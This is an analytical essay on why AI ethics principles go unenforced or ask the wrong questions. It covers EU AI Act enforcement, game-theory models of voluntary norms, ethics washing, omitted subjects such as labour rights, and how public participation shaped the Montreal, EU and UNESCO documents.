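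The fourth difference is accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. A professional society for computing can expel a member, but the member can usually keep writing software because the work needs no licence. Drafters could describe a penalty in detail, but somebody with power over developers would have to impose it. Mittelstadt therefore suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, and finds it odd to license doctors but not the people who build software to replace their judgment.

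### What the EU can now enforce

Europe has gone furthest towards holding AI developers accountable, though it regulates companies instead of licensing individuals. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models, order changes and impose fines. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

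Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out that the providers' duties had applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone. Even now, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

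The hacking incidents are the first serious test. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered some documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The publisher of a principles document could only have repeated a voluntary request. In early December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The outcome is uncertain, partly because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

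The rules for many everyday uses of AI will apply later. The Act classes software for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the rules for such systems will apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant with a complaint must rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. Mittelstadt's description of AI as lacking a unified regulatory framework is out of date in Europe, but the new framework still offers little to the people in the bank and hiring examples.

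### Why companies might break a promise they support

Missing institutions explain why nobody stops a company from breaking its principles, but not why it would want to. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) explains the motive as a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason to leave the effort to others. Following a principle may mean paying for extra tests or turning down a lucrative military contract, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

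LaCroix and Mohseni argue that writing more principles does not solve this. Hagendorff, for example, proposed that AI ethics should pay more attention to developers' virtues, but "developers should be virtuous" is another principle that nobody enforces, so it has the same problem. The same argument applies to Dotan's requirements for a responsible process, because a company with a reason to ignore its principles may also have a reason to skip the consultation.

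To find out when cooperation might spread anyway, the two researchers built a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through imitation. A population of 100 AI researchers divides into small groups representing laboratories or university departments. Each person starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows a proposed norm, giving up a fraction c of the endowment, or ignores it. If enough people in a group follow the norm, the group avoids harm. If too few do, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment with probability r, an average loss of r × m each.

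Suppose a group of four needs two followers, following reduces the payoff by 0.1, and failure reduces it by 0.4 on average. These numbers are only an example, but the payoffs come from the model's formula.

| Followers in the group | Payoff to each follower | Payoff to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | – |

Within any group, people who ignore the norm do better by 0.1 than those who follow it. But someone whose choice would decide the outcome has a good reason to follow. If exactly one of the other three follows, joining in raises a person's payoff from 0.6 to 0.9. If none of the others follows, or if two or three already do, joining in doesn't change the outcome and lowers the person's payoff by 0.1.

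The people in the model do not calculate any of this. They imitate each other. The model repeatedly picks two at random and compares how well their strategies do on average across the possible groups. The first person then copies the second with this probability:

**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(λ × (own payoff − other person's payoff)))**

λ sets how strongly payoffs influence people's choice of strategy, and LaCroix and Mohseni set it at 5. Someone whose strategy earns 0.1 less than another person's will copy the better strategy 62 per cent of the time, and someone whose strategy earns 0.1 more will still copy the worse one 38 per cent of the time. The model also includes random changes of strategy to represent experiments and mistakes.

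Depending on the settings, the population may spend nearly all its time with hardly anyone following the norm, or settle into a lasting mixture of followers and non-followers. Following the norm rarely wins outright. Followers do better when the norm is easy to follow and the expected loss from failure is high. They also do better in small groups, and this effect is surprisingly large. In a group of one, a person who follows the norm guarantees success. In a very large group, one person's choice almost never changes the outcome, even though following the norm is just as hard.

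LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend starting with voluntary norms that are easy to comply with, in small groups such as single laboratories. They also warn against combining many norms in one document. If a laboratory had a 90 per cent chance of keeping each of ten independent promises, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of keeping all ten. They suggest that UNESCO's recommendation, then still a draft, make a few modest proposals and let each country fill in the details. They also support consulting experts and the public, since each group may underestimate some risks. Their incentive argument therefore supports parts of process reform, including Dotan's preference for separate documents.

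The model does not show that enforcement is necessary. It leaves out punishments and rewards, and in some settings people cooperate without them. It also assumes that anyone who agrees to follow a norm will follow it, which critics of principles documents doubt. LaCroix and Mohseni treat their results as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence, and add that even in medicine, guidelines can fail when doctors agree with them but have competing incentives.

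The model also assumes that when a group fails, its own members bear the loss, so it overstates the prospects for voluntary cooperation on many AI harms. When hiring software treats applicants unfairly, most of the loss falls on the applicants, so the company's r × m may be close to zero. In that case the model predicts that ignoring the norm will win, even if following it costs little. Voluntary cooperation has better prospects when a failure would hurt the whole industry, as a disastrous accident might.

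### A pledge between two firms

A simpler example, with illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, can include the penalty missing from the model. Two AI firms pledge to have outsiders test their models before release. Keeping the pledge costs a firm 3. Each firm that keeps it gives both firms a benefit of 2, because customers become more willing to trust AI.

| | Second firm keeps the pledge | Second firm breaks it |
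|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps the pledge** | 1 each | First gets −1, second gets 2 |
| **First firm breaks it** | First gets 2, second gets −1 | 0 each |

If both firms keep the pledge, each receives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is better than the 0 each receives if both break it. But a firm always gets 1 more by breaking it. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the other firm keeps the pledge, and 0 instead of −1 if the other firm breaks it. Each firm would still gain by breaking the pledge even if both had helped to write it, understood it perfectly and agreed with every word.

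Now suppose a regulator detects and proves a breach of the pledge with probability q, and then imposes a penalty f. The expected penalty is q × f, so the firm does better by keeping the pledge only if q × f is greater than 1. Clear wording raises q, because it is easier to prove that a firm skipped "an outside test before release" than that it failed to "test responsibly". But if f is zero, the expected penalty is zero however clear the wording is.

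With a penalty of 5, whether the firms keep the pledge depends on its wording. If the text is vague and q is 0.1, the expected penalty is only 0.5 and they break the pledge. If it is clear and q is 0.5, the expected penalty is 2.5 and they keep it. The claim that better drafting is useless without enforcement is correct for the first case, where f is zero, but it does not follow that drafting never matters.

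The regulator could make even the vague text work by raising the penalty above 10. But vague wording also makes it easier to wrongly penalise a firm that keeps the pledge. If that happens with probability e, keeping the pledge is profitable only if (q − e) × f is greater than 1. With q at 0.1 and e at 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed 20, and an honest firm would have a 5% chance of paying it.

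Penalties also have to be large enough to matter to a large company. Under the AI Act's 3 per cent limit, a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If its managers put the chance of the maximum fine at 10 per cent, their expected loss would be €60 million, which they might accept to release a model a few months before a rival. The dispute over whether the Act covers the hacking incidents also matters, because doubts about what the law covers lower the chance of a fine even when the fine would be large.

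Publicity can also act as a penalty if customers leave or staff resign when a company breaks a promise. Mittelstadt accepts that a damaged reputation may influence companies, but only while the public remembers the offence. Someone also has to notice the offence, which is harder when a promise is as loosely worded as the Paris Call's.

### Ethics as a substitute for law

Unlike the two firms, a real company might gain something merely by making a pledge. Mittelstadt observes that developers lose nothing by signing an unenforceable code and can immediately improve their reputation. Signing may also give policymakers a reason not to regulate. This is the basis of the charge of ethics washing. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) compares ethics washing to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

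Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that policymakers who are unable or unwilling to regulate turn to ethics as the easy option, so that "ethics" becomes a new name for industry self-regulation. Wagner describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. The company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government. Even if she was sincere, Wagner argues, talking about ethics allowed the company to avoid a question about the law.

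The European Commission planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asks why it did not just call for companies to respect those rights. People can go to court when their rights are violated, but not when a company breaches voluntary guidelines. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without specifying what would trigger it, so Wagner expected that companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission acted.

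Wagner does not reject ethics, but sets six conditions for taking an organisation's commitments seriously. Several resemble process reform, such as consulting affected people early and regularly, and being open about the reasons for decisions. But Wagner also requires independent outside oversight, a guarantee that ethics will not replace human rights, and a clear account of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. A company could meet all of Dotan's requirements without meeting any of these three.

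Metzinger argues that the longer companies keep an ethical debate going, the longer they can delay laws that would disrupt their business. In an opinion article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy, but still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

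The guidelines may have delayed binding law for a while. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that the group that wrote them was also supposed to recommend laws, but broke off that discussion in November 2018 for fear of missing its deadline for the guidelines. The discussion was still on hold when the guidelines came out the following April. But the guidelines did not prevent binding law, even if the industry representatives hoped they would. The Commission later drew on them for its legal proposals, which may have made the law easier to write, and published the draft AI Act in 2021.

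### What the charge leaves standing

Some critics extend the charge from companies' documents to the whole subject of ethics. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls it ridiculous to think that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics, and describes the ethicists they hire as part of a "propaganda mill". Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) warns against this step and calls it "ethics bashing", which means treating moral philosophy as if it were nothing more than a company's ethics board or publicity campaign.

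Like Lundgren, Bietti separates ethical inquiry from what companies do with it. Such inquiry does not favour self-regulation over any other policy, and a philosopher could use it to argue for banning a product or to question whether a company should have an ethics board at all. Critics of ethics washing also rely on ethical reasoning when they judge it wrong for companies to deceive the public and escape responsibility for harm. Green (2021) similarly argues that the real dispute is over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it, since hardly anyone opposes being ethical.

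Bietti's reply is a stronger defence of ethical reasoning than of principles documents. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, accepts the distinction but suspects that ethics based on principles is especially easy to misuse. A company can copy a list of abstract principles without examining anything it does. Van Maanen would start from detailed study of particular cases, and cites a 1970s American commission on medical research whose members usually agreed about specific cases but began to differ when they turned to general moral reasoning. Starting from cases might make ethics washing harder, because a company would have to discuss real products. But the company could still choose the cases, and might study a harmless translation tool at length while avoiding a product it sells to the police.

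### Companies that mean what they publish

A company that breaks its principles may never have intended to keep them, or it may have been sincere but given way when a rival threatened to release a product first. Outsiders can't tell which from the broken promise alone, and Google's decision to drop its pledge on AI weapons fits either explanation. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms' uses of ethics vary considerably. Some firms are probably cynical and others sincere.

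Even without greedy managers, a sincere company can come under pressure from investors who want faster growth or customers who choose a cheaper product that nobody has tested properly. Harcourt warns that people can blame AI to avoid facing their own part in what it does, and this applies to buyers as well as producers.

The distinction affects how much enforcement is needed. Suppose the managers of one firm in the pledge example dislike breaking their word enough to offset 0.6 of the gain from doing so. Breaking the pledge still leaves them 0.4 better off than keeping it, so without a penalty they break it. Under the vague text, a penalty of 5 amounts to an expected penalty of 0.5, which is just enough to make them keep it. Managers who don't mind breaking their word would need an expected penalty twice as large. The professional culture Seger hopes for could therefore make weak enforcement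 work, even if the culture was too weak to work alone.

Whether a company supports binding rules is one clue to its sincerity. In the pledge example, both firms do better if an effective penalty makes both keep their promise, so a sincere firm has a reason to support one, while a firm that wants only the reputation has a reason to oppose it. Klöver and Fanta report that Digitaleurope, the trade association whose head sat on the European expert group, saw little need for stricter laws. That fits the charge of ethics washing, but it is weak evidence about any one member company. A sincere company could also oppose a law because it thought the law was badly designed.

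Companies can also give up some control to outsiders. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI work, but Munn notes that the council would have had no power to stop a project. A company interested only in its image probably wouldn't risk letting outsiders block a release or publish a critical audit without its permission.

Process reform could help a sincere company, where an engineer could point to a clear sentence in the principles when a manager wanted to skip a test. But an insincere company could advertise its long consultation and diverse panel, and the public might trust it more.

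## The case that the documents ask the wrong questions

A company could keep every promise in its principles and still do harm if the principles leave out the decision that causes it. After researchers showed that commercial face-analysis tools made more mistakes with dark-skinned people, Microsoft worked to make its own tool accurate for every skin tone. The technologist Nabil Hassein asked who would benefit from machines that can reliably identify Black people. If police use the tool mainly in neighbourhoods they already watch closely, greater accuracy could leave residents worse off. A principle of fairness, as engineers usually read it, gives them a reason to fix the errors but doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the police should have the tool.

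### What seven statements took for granted

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) describes that dispute and argues that prominent ethics statements tend to shut out questions like Hassein's. Greene and his colleagues examined seven statements published between December 2015 and May 2018 by bodies including OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and the drafters of the Montreal Declaration. They used frame analysis, which looks at what a text presents as the problem, whom it presents as able to solve it, and what it leaves out.

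The drafters mostly assumed that AI was coming whatever anyone decided. The Partnership on AI said that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. The Montreal drafters asked whether a machine should be allowed to kill an animal, but the principles they proposed were about designing AI to do good. Greene and colleagues conclude that no statement offered "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, written by human rights groups, came closest by asking companies to "consider" not deploying a system when the risk of violating rights is too high.

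If AI is coming anyway, the remaining task is to design it well. The statements scrutinise design decisions far more than business decisions, such as what to sell and to whom. Former technology workers founded the Center for Humane Technology to oppose businesses that compete for people's attention, yet most of its proposals were changes to design, and Facebook and Google adopted several of them. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters, 2022), a larger review covering 47 guidelines, also reports that relatively few such documents centre on the ethics of business decisions.

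The statements also leave oversight mainly to experts, first technical and then legal. The Partnership on AI distinguished experts, who would give guidance, from other stakeholders, whose concerns it would hear and pass on to researchers. Consulting many people then becomes a reason to trust the result, even when the people consulted can't change it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its AI ethics board no veto. Its chief executive said it would be "naive and counterproductive" to deny police the new technologies.

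Seven statements are a small sample, and another team might have interpreted them differently. Greene and colleagues had no access to the decisions about whom to invite, and they say their explanation for why critical researchers were missing is speculative. Their finding about "not building" also dated quickly, because Google published its pledge not to develop AI weapons the month after their sample ended. But the assumption that AI must go ahead is still common. The first Dumfries House heading calls AI an essential engine of human progress, a premise that would fit poorly with discussing whether to build a particular system. The same document reserves some decisions for humans, so its drafters were willing to rule out certain uses.

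### Who gains power

A focus on design may also direct attention to people who can't change much. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, points out that individual engineers have little influence over corporate strategy. Executives can hide a project's purpose from them, and those who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the project continues. Green attributes the most notable improvements to collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars. Google, for example, withdrew from a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage after employees objected, and only then wrote its AI principles. A few years later it was pursuing new defence contracts.

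The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2025), in the *Conclusion* of *The Ethics of AI*, rejects the question "Is this AI application good or bad?" because it leaves out whose good is at issue and who is asking. Mühlhoff would instead ask who benefits, who gains power, who gets a hearing and which business model drives the product. The central question is then the political one of whether people want these companies to be allowed to make this technology, given its effects on everyone.

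Hiring software shows what this can add. Suppose a town has eight warehouses, and each manager accepts one applicant in five. If the managers judge independently, someone who applies to all eight has an 83 per cent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.8⁸). If all eight instead buy the same software, which gives each applicant a single score and accepts the top fifth, each warehouse still accepts one in five. But anyone the software rejects gets no offers, so the chance of an offer falls to 20 per cent. Real managers share some prejudices, so the true drop would be smaller. An auditor who checked one warehouse for fairness would find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the supplier's control over hiring across the town.

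Asking who gains power doesn't settle how much power is too much, though. A document of Mühlhoff's questions would guide action no better than a list of values. Mühlhoff wants the answers to lead to regulation, so this matters less for the theory than for anyone hoping to turn it into better principles. Mühlhoff is also too dismissive of researchers who measure bias, calling their work a free service to the industry. A better risk score helps a defendant whom the court's old score would have wrongly flagged, whether or not the court should be using one.

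### What the surveys found missing

Surveys of the documents have found subjects that few of them discuss. In an early version of his survey of major guidelines, Hagendorff recorded which subjects each of 21 documents covered. Only one covered the hidden labour and resources behind AI, such as data labelling, content moderation, energy and materials. Two covered whistleblower protection, and two covered cultural differences in what counts as ethical design. Only the Montreal Declaration covered democratic control of AI. Very few of the 200 documents in Corrêa's larger survey included truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights among their values, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*.

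A subject can be missing from a count because of how the researcher coded it. Hagendorff reports that no guideline discussed existential threats, but the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, one of the 21 guidelines he reviewed, call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Subjects can also become more popular over time. The Dumfries House Principles cover both existential risk and AI's use of energy, water and land.

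The most recent evidence concerns work. In October 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, published a working paper by two of its staff, Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan. Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026) reports the paper's main figures, which come from a review of 245 guidelines, *Governing AI in the World of Work*. More than 60 per cent of the guidelines discussed AI in the context of work, but fewer than 20 per cent mentioned the ILO or its standards. A slightly larger group referred to the ILO's basic principles without naming them. According to the review's abstract, language models helped to sort the documents' content into seven themes, none of which was work.

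The citation figure is a weak measure of concern for workers. A guideline could require an employer to consult its staff without mentioning the ILO, and ILO officials have an interest in having their standards cited. More importantly, Agustí-Panareda and Samaan compare the ILO's standards with Floridi and Cowls's five principles and find considerable agreement on justice, beneficence and non-maleficence. But they find no clear equivalent among the principles for the right to collective bargaining, through which workers negotiate as a group.

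The difference matters when, for example, a warehouse starts using AI to assign shifts. A manager who follows the usual principles might explain to each worker why she has to work on Sunday, let her appeal, and check that the software treats men and women alike. Each worker would still face the employer alone. With collective bargaining, the workers could refuse the software unless it gave everyone two weeks' notice of their shifts. None of the five principles gives them that power, because autonomy, as most guidelines use the word, belongs to individuals.

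### Which omissions a better process could repair

Reformers could fix some of these gaps by inviting people who know about them. Others depend on the remit, meaning the questions that the convening organisation allows the drafters to consider. The right-hand column below is an inference from the nature of each subject, and none of the surveys tested it.

| Missing subject | How often it appeared | What would probably bring it in |
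|---|---|---|
| Hidden labour and resource costs | 1 of 21 guidelines | Inviting data labellers, content moderators and people who live near data centres |
| Cultural differences in design | 2 of 21 | Inviting authors from more countries |
| International labour standards | Fewer than 20% of 245 | Inviting unions or labour lawyers |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 2 of 21 | Inviting employees, if their employer allows the subject |
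| Collective bargaining | No clear equivalent in the five principles | Inviting unions, if the employer allows the subject |
| Democratic control of AI | 1 of 21 | A wider remit |
| Not building a system | 1 of 7, as something to "consider" | A wider remit |

A 2026 meeting gives some idea of what happens when unions take part. Governments, employers and workers spent five days in Geneva agreeing the ILO's first conclusions on AI in manufacturing, according to Digital Watch's *ILO sets first global framework for AI use in manufacturing sector*. The global union federation IndustriALL reports that the text covers labour inspection, new risks to health and safety, and the need to share the gains from technology. Companies' AI principles rarely cover these subjects. But the ILO exists to deal with labour, so its remit would have favoured these subjects whoever attended. Digital Watch describes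 the aim as shaping how factories bring in AI, which leaves much less room to discuss whether they should.

### Why the agenda matters more than the number of people

Whoever sets a group's agenda decides which questions it discusses and which answers it can give. Suppose a town council wants to buy facial recognition cameras and consults 100 residents, whose preferences are as follows.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
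|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No cameras | Cameras with safeguards | Cameras without safeguards |
| 30 | Cameras with safeguards | Cameras without safeguards | No cameras |
| 15 | Cameras without safeguards | Cameras with safeguards | No cameras |

If the council asks only whether the cameras should have safeguards, 85 residents say yes and 15 say no. The council can truthfully announce that 85 per cent chose cameras with safeguards, even though 55 of the 100 would have preferred no cameras if given that option.

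Consulting more people only gives the council a more exact answer to its own question. With a random sample of 100, the figure of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and with 10,000 the margin is less than one point. Changing the question could matter more than adding thousands of respondents, since the result could change if even one resident had the right to add "no cameras" to the list.

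Green gives the example of a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering at a time when the public was demanding more say. The organisers kept the most controversial uses, biological warfare and human genetic engineering, off the agenda. The biologists then presented the remaining issues as a technical problem that only they could credibly discuss.

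Green sees a parallel in the European Commission's expert group, where Thomas Metzinger's job was to propose "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow. Metzinger says industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" had the red lines removed. This is only one disappointed member's account, but the group already had 52 members, and adding a few dozen more probably would not have helped if the same people could still remove the question of what to prohibit. EU legislators, who had the power to consider bans, later prohibited several uses in the AI Act, including some kinds of social scoring.

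A convener may leave a subject off a meeting's agenda because there isn't time for it, and participants can go beyond the question they were invited to answer. In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway, nine of the 12 members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had no veto but helped to stop both products, although the second time it took resignations and bad publicity.

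Letting participants add questions would itself be a process reform, so a better process could in principle fix even the omissions at the bottom of the table. But the convener has to agree, and a company that has already spent heavily on a product has good reason to refuse. Dotan's requirements would allow that, because they oblige an organisation to take feedback but let it decide what the feedback is about. Stix comes closer to letting participants add questions by having outsiders raise problems before drafting starts, though the drafters still choose which problems to take up.

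### Starting from rights and labour law

Some critics would avoid the convener's control by starting from human rights, which people have whether or not an organisation includes them in its values. Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Elizabeth Gibbons argued for this in 2021, after reviewing 15 guidelines they had chosen as especially strong on human rights. Only about half were grounded in international human rights law. Many of the rest mentioned rights but concentrated on privacy, with little about inequality or how anyone could hold a company to account.

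Human rights standards also apply to the business decisions that Greene and colleagues found missing. The UN Human Rights Council's 2023 resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* recalls that companies should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through their business relationships, even when they did not contribute to it. A company that sells face recognition to the police would therefore have to consider what the police will do with it, even if the technology is accurate.

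A rights approach can also rule out using a system at all. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI, without a vote. According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), the resolution requires a ban on any application that does not respect human rights. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany explains that the resolution affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, and lists decent labour standards among the things at risk. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

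Such texts have omissions of their own because states negotiate them. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a civil society statement on the council's session, regrets that the resolution does not deal sufficiently with AI surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. Governments that use AI to watch protesters may prefer a resolution that is weak on these subjects. In its 2023 resolution, the council had listed both freedoms among those at risk. Freedom of association is also the basis of collective bargaining, so the resolution is weak on one of the subjects that the ILO paper found missing from ethics guidelines.

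The main objection to treating rights as a cure for vague principles is that rights need interpretation too. In its 2023 resolution the council stressed that "certain applications" of AI pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, but it did not name them. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still calling for common red lines in September 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises a long report that Türk's office had published three months earlier to clarify what human rights law requires of states.

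A case from Moscow shows why a broad right is hard to apply and how having a court helps. Police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this intrusion into his private life was not "necessary in a democratic society", given that his protest was peaceful. The right to private life did not settle the case by itself, and the court might rule differently if police were looking for a kidnapper. But the judges published their reasons, and lawyers can use them in the next case. Glukhin himself gained less, since Russia had already left the Council of Europe and did not accept the court's rulings.

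Labour law has similar strengths and limits. AIPOWW's *AI Tracker* lists freedom of association and collective bargaining first among the ILO's five fundamental principles, and ILO bodies monitor how governments apply the organisation's standards. The ILO has also begun to write rules about AI. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, counts the provisions on management by algorithm among the main achievements of the negotiations on a convention for platform workers, such as delivery riders. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has never ratified the ILO's two main conventions on organising and bargaining.

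### What a short text can leave out

Defenders can reply that no single document has to cover everything. A hospital's AI principles need not restate the law on strikes, and fewer people read long documents. Hagendorff's figures show that length does not guarantee full coverage. Microsoft's principles ran to 75 words and touched on six subjects. The first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* ran to more than 108,000 words and covered 18, but did not discuss AI's hidden costs.

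The reply works best when some other rule covers the missing subject. A German company can leave collective bargaining out of its principles because German law already gives its works council a say over software that monitors staff. In a country without such a law, the same omission leaves workers with no rule to appeal to. Lack of space also can't fully explain why so many documents leave out the same things. If drafters had just run out of room, their omissions would probably vary more, with some documents dropping privacy and others keeping whistleblowers. Copying between documents explains part of the pattern, and the shared interests of the organisations that publish them may explain some of the rest.

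Defenders have a better answer to the criticism about whether to build AI at all. A charity and its invited guests have no authority to ban a technology for everyone else, so they could reasonably leave that decision to parliaments and voters. But then they should not take a side themselves, as the Dumfries House drafters did when they opened with the claim that AI is essential to human progress. They could have written instead that their principles apply to whatever AI a society decides to allow.

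## Does wider participation change what a document says?

Reformers such as Dotan and Stix expect a document to improve when more kinds of people help write it. Several organisations have tried this, and in some cases an earlier draft or a rival text survives, so readers can see what changed.

### A survey of 47 documents

In 2023, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon and three colleagues published a study of how 47 major AI ethics documents were produced. Only 18 (38 per cent) reported any engagement with stakeholders, and four (9 per cent) reported involving citizens. Companies were the least likely to involve anyone. The researchers judged that documents produced with stakeholder engagement gave more comprehensive guidance and were easier to apply, as reformers would predict.

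The researchers also looked for an account of how the authors had reached their ethical conclusions, and found one in only seven of the documents (15 per cent). The other 40 may have been written using a method that was not described, and some may have involved consultation that was not mentioned. The researchers also defined engagement strictly, so if an alliance of companies and charities drafted a text entirely in its own committees, they counted it as having engaged nobody.

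The researchers judged quality by reading the documents and rating how complete their guidance was. No developer tried to follow the guidance. A long document with many clauses would probably score well even if the clauses were loosely worded. The same two researchers assessed both participation and quality in every document, so knowing that the public had been consulted could have affected their quality ratings.

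The correlation could also come from the kind of organisation that wrote each document. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a comparison of 112 documents in which the private sector's covered a narrower range of ethical topics and also involved less participation. Suppose a sample has 20 documents from companies and 20 from public bodies, and consultation makes no difference to quality. The numbers might look like this:

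| Issuer | Detailed documents, with consultation | Detailed documents, without consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Public bodies | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| All | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

In the bottom row, the share of detailed documents is nearly twice as high with consultation only because public bodies both consult more and write in more detail. An organisation that has allowed a year and a large staff for a detailed document also has more time to consult. Comparing drafts of the same document avoids some of these problems.

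### Drafts from Montreal, Brussels and UNESCO

Three of the best-known documents drew on people outside the core drafting team, but in different ways.

| Document | Who took part | How they came to take part | Who wrote the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Declaration (2018) | More than 500 citizens, experts and others | Mostly by answering open invitations | A team of researchers |
| EU ethics guidelines (2019) | 52 experts, then more than 500 commenters | The Commission chose the experts, and anyone could comment | The experts |
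| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | 24 experts, then the public, then governments | UNESCO chose the experts from every region, and governments sent delegates | The governments' negotiators |

The Montreal team published a first version in November 2017 with seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Participants then discussed scenarios set in 2025 in fields such as health and policing. The final *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has ten principles. Solidarity, prudence, diversity and sustainable development are new headings, and knowledge no longer has its own. Under one clause, working conditions should be acceptable at every stage from mining to data processing. Hardly any other guideline in Hagendorff's survey covered this subject.

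It is hard to know how many of these changes came from the public. The researchers who organised the workshops also wrote the final text, and they could have added sustainable development without the workshops.

The drafters still call their principles "general and abstract", although some clauses are specific. For example, chatbot users should be able to tell that they are not talking to a person, and only a human may decide to kill. The Dumfries House Principles contain the same rule about killing, so a closed group can evidently arrive at such a rule, or copy it from a more open group.

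The European guidelines changed noticeably between the draft of December 2018 and the final version four months later. The experts reduced the ten requirements to seven, mainly by merging some, but also added a new one on social and environmental well-being. They also made obeying the law a separate part of what they called trustworthy AI. These changes followed the public consultation, but the experts had continued to argue among themselves and could have made some of the changes without it.

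The consultation did not bring back the red lines that Metzinger had helped to draft. By his account, the group's chair had asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable" before industry representatives objected to the phrase "red lines". The group dropped three of the proposed prohibitions and weakened the rest. The December draft already called the remaining subjects, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens, "critical concerns". Members of the public could object to that wording, but they could not compare it with the stronger version, which they had not seen.

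Researchers have little evidence to check this account against. Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, note that critics often allege hidden political motives behind such documents but lack a robust method for establishing them. Published drafts would at least show when a prohibition was removed.

UNESCO's experts came from a much wider range of countries, and a South African philosopher, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, chaired them. The final recommendation includes the value of living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It describes every human as belonging to a greater whole, which thrives when its parts can thrive. This is close to the Ubuntu tradition, and it partly answers Carman and Rosman's complaint that AI frameworks neglect communitarian values. Similar ideas exist in other traditions, so the wording may have several sources.

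The recommendation is also firmer than the European guidelines in one respect, since it rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China endorsed it along with UNESCO's other member states. A government that conducts extensive surveillance may find this sentence easier to accept in a non-binding document than in a treaty. It could also argue that its own cameras don't amount to "mass" surveillance, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the governments agreed on what the sentence rules out.

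### A constitution from a thousand Americans

None of these cases shows what the drafters would have written without the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing a list of principles from the public with one that Anthropic had already written. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the experiment with Anthropic in 2023.

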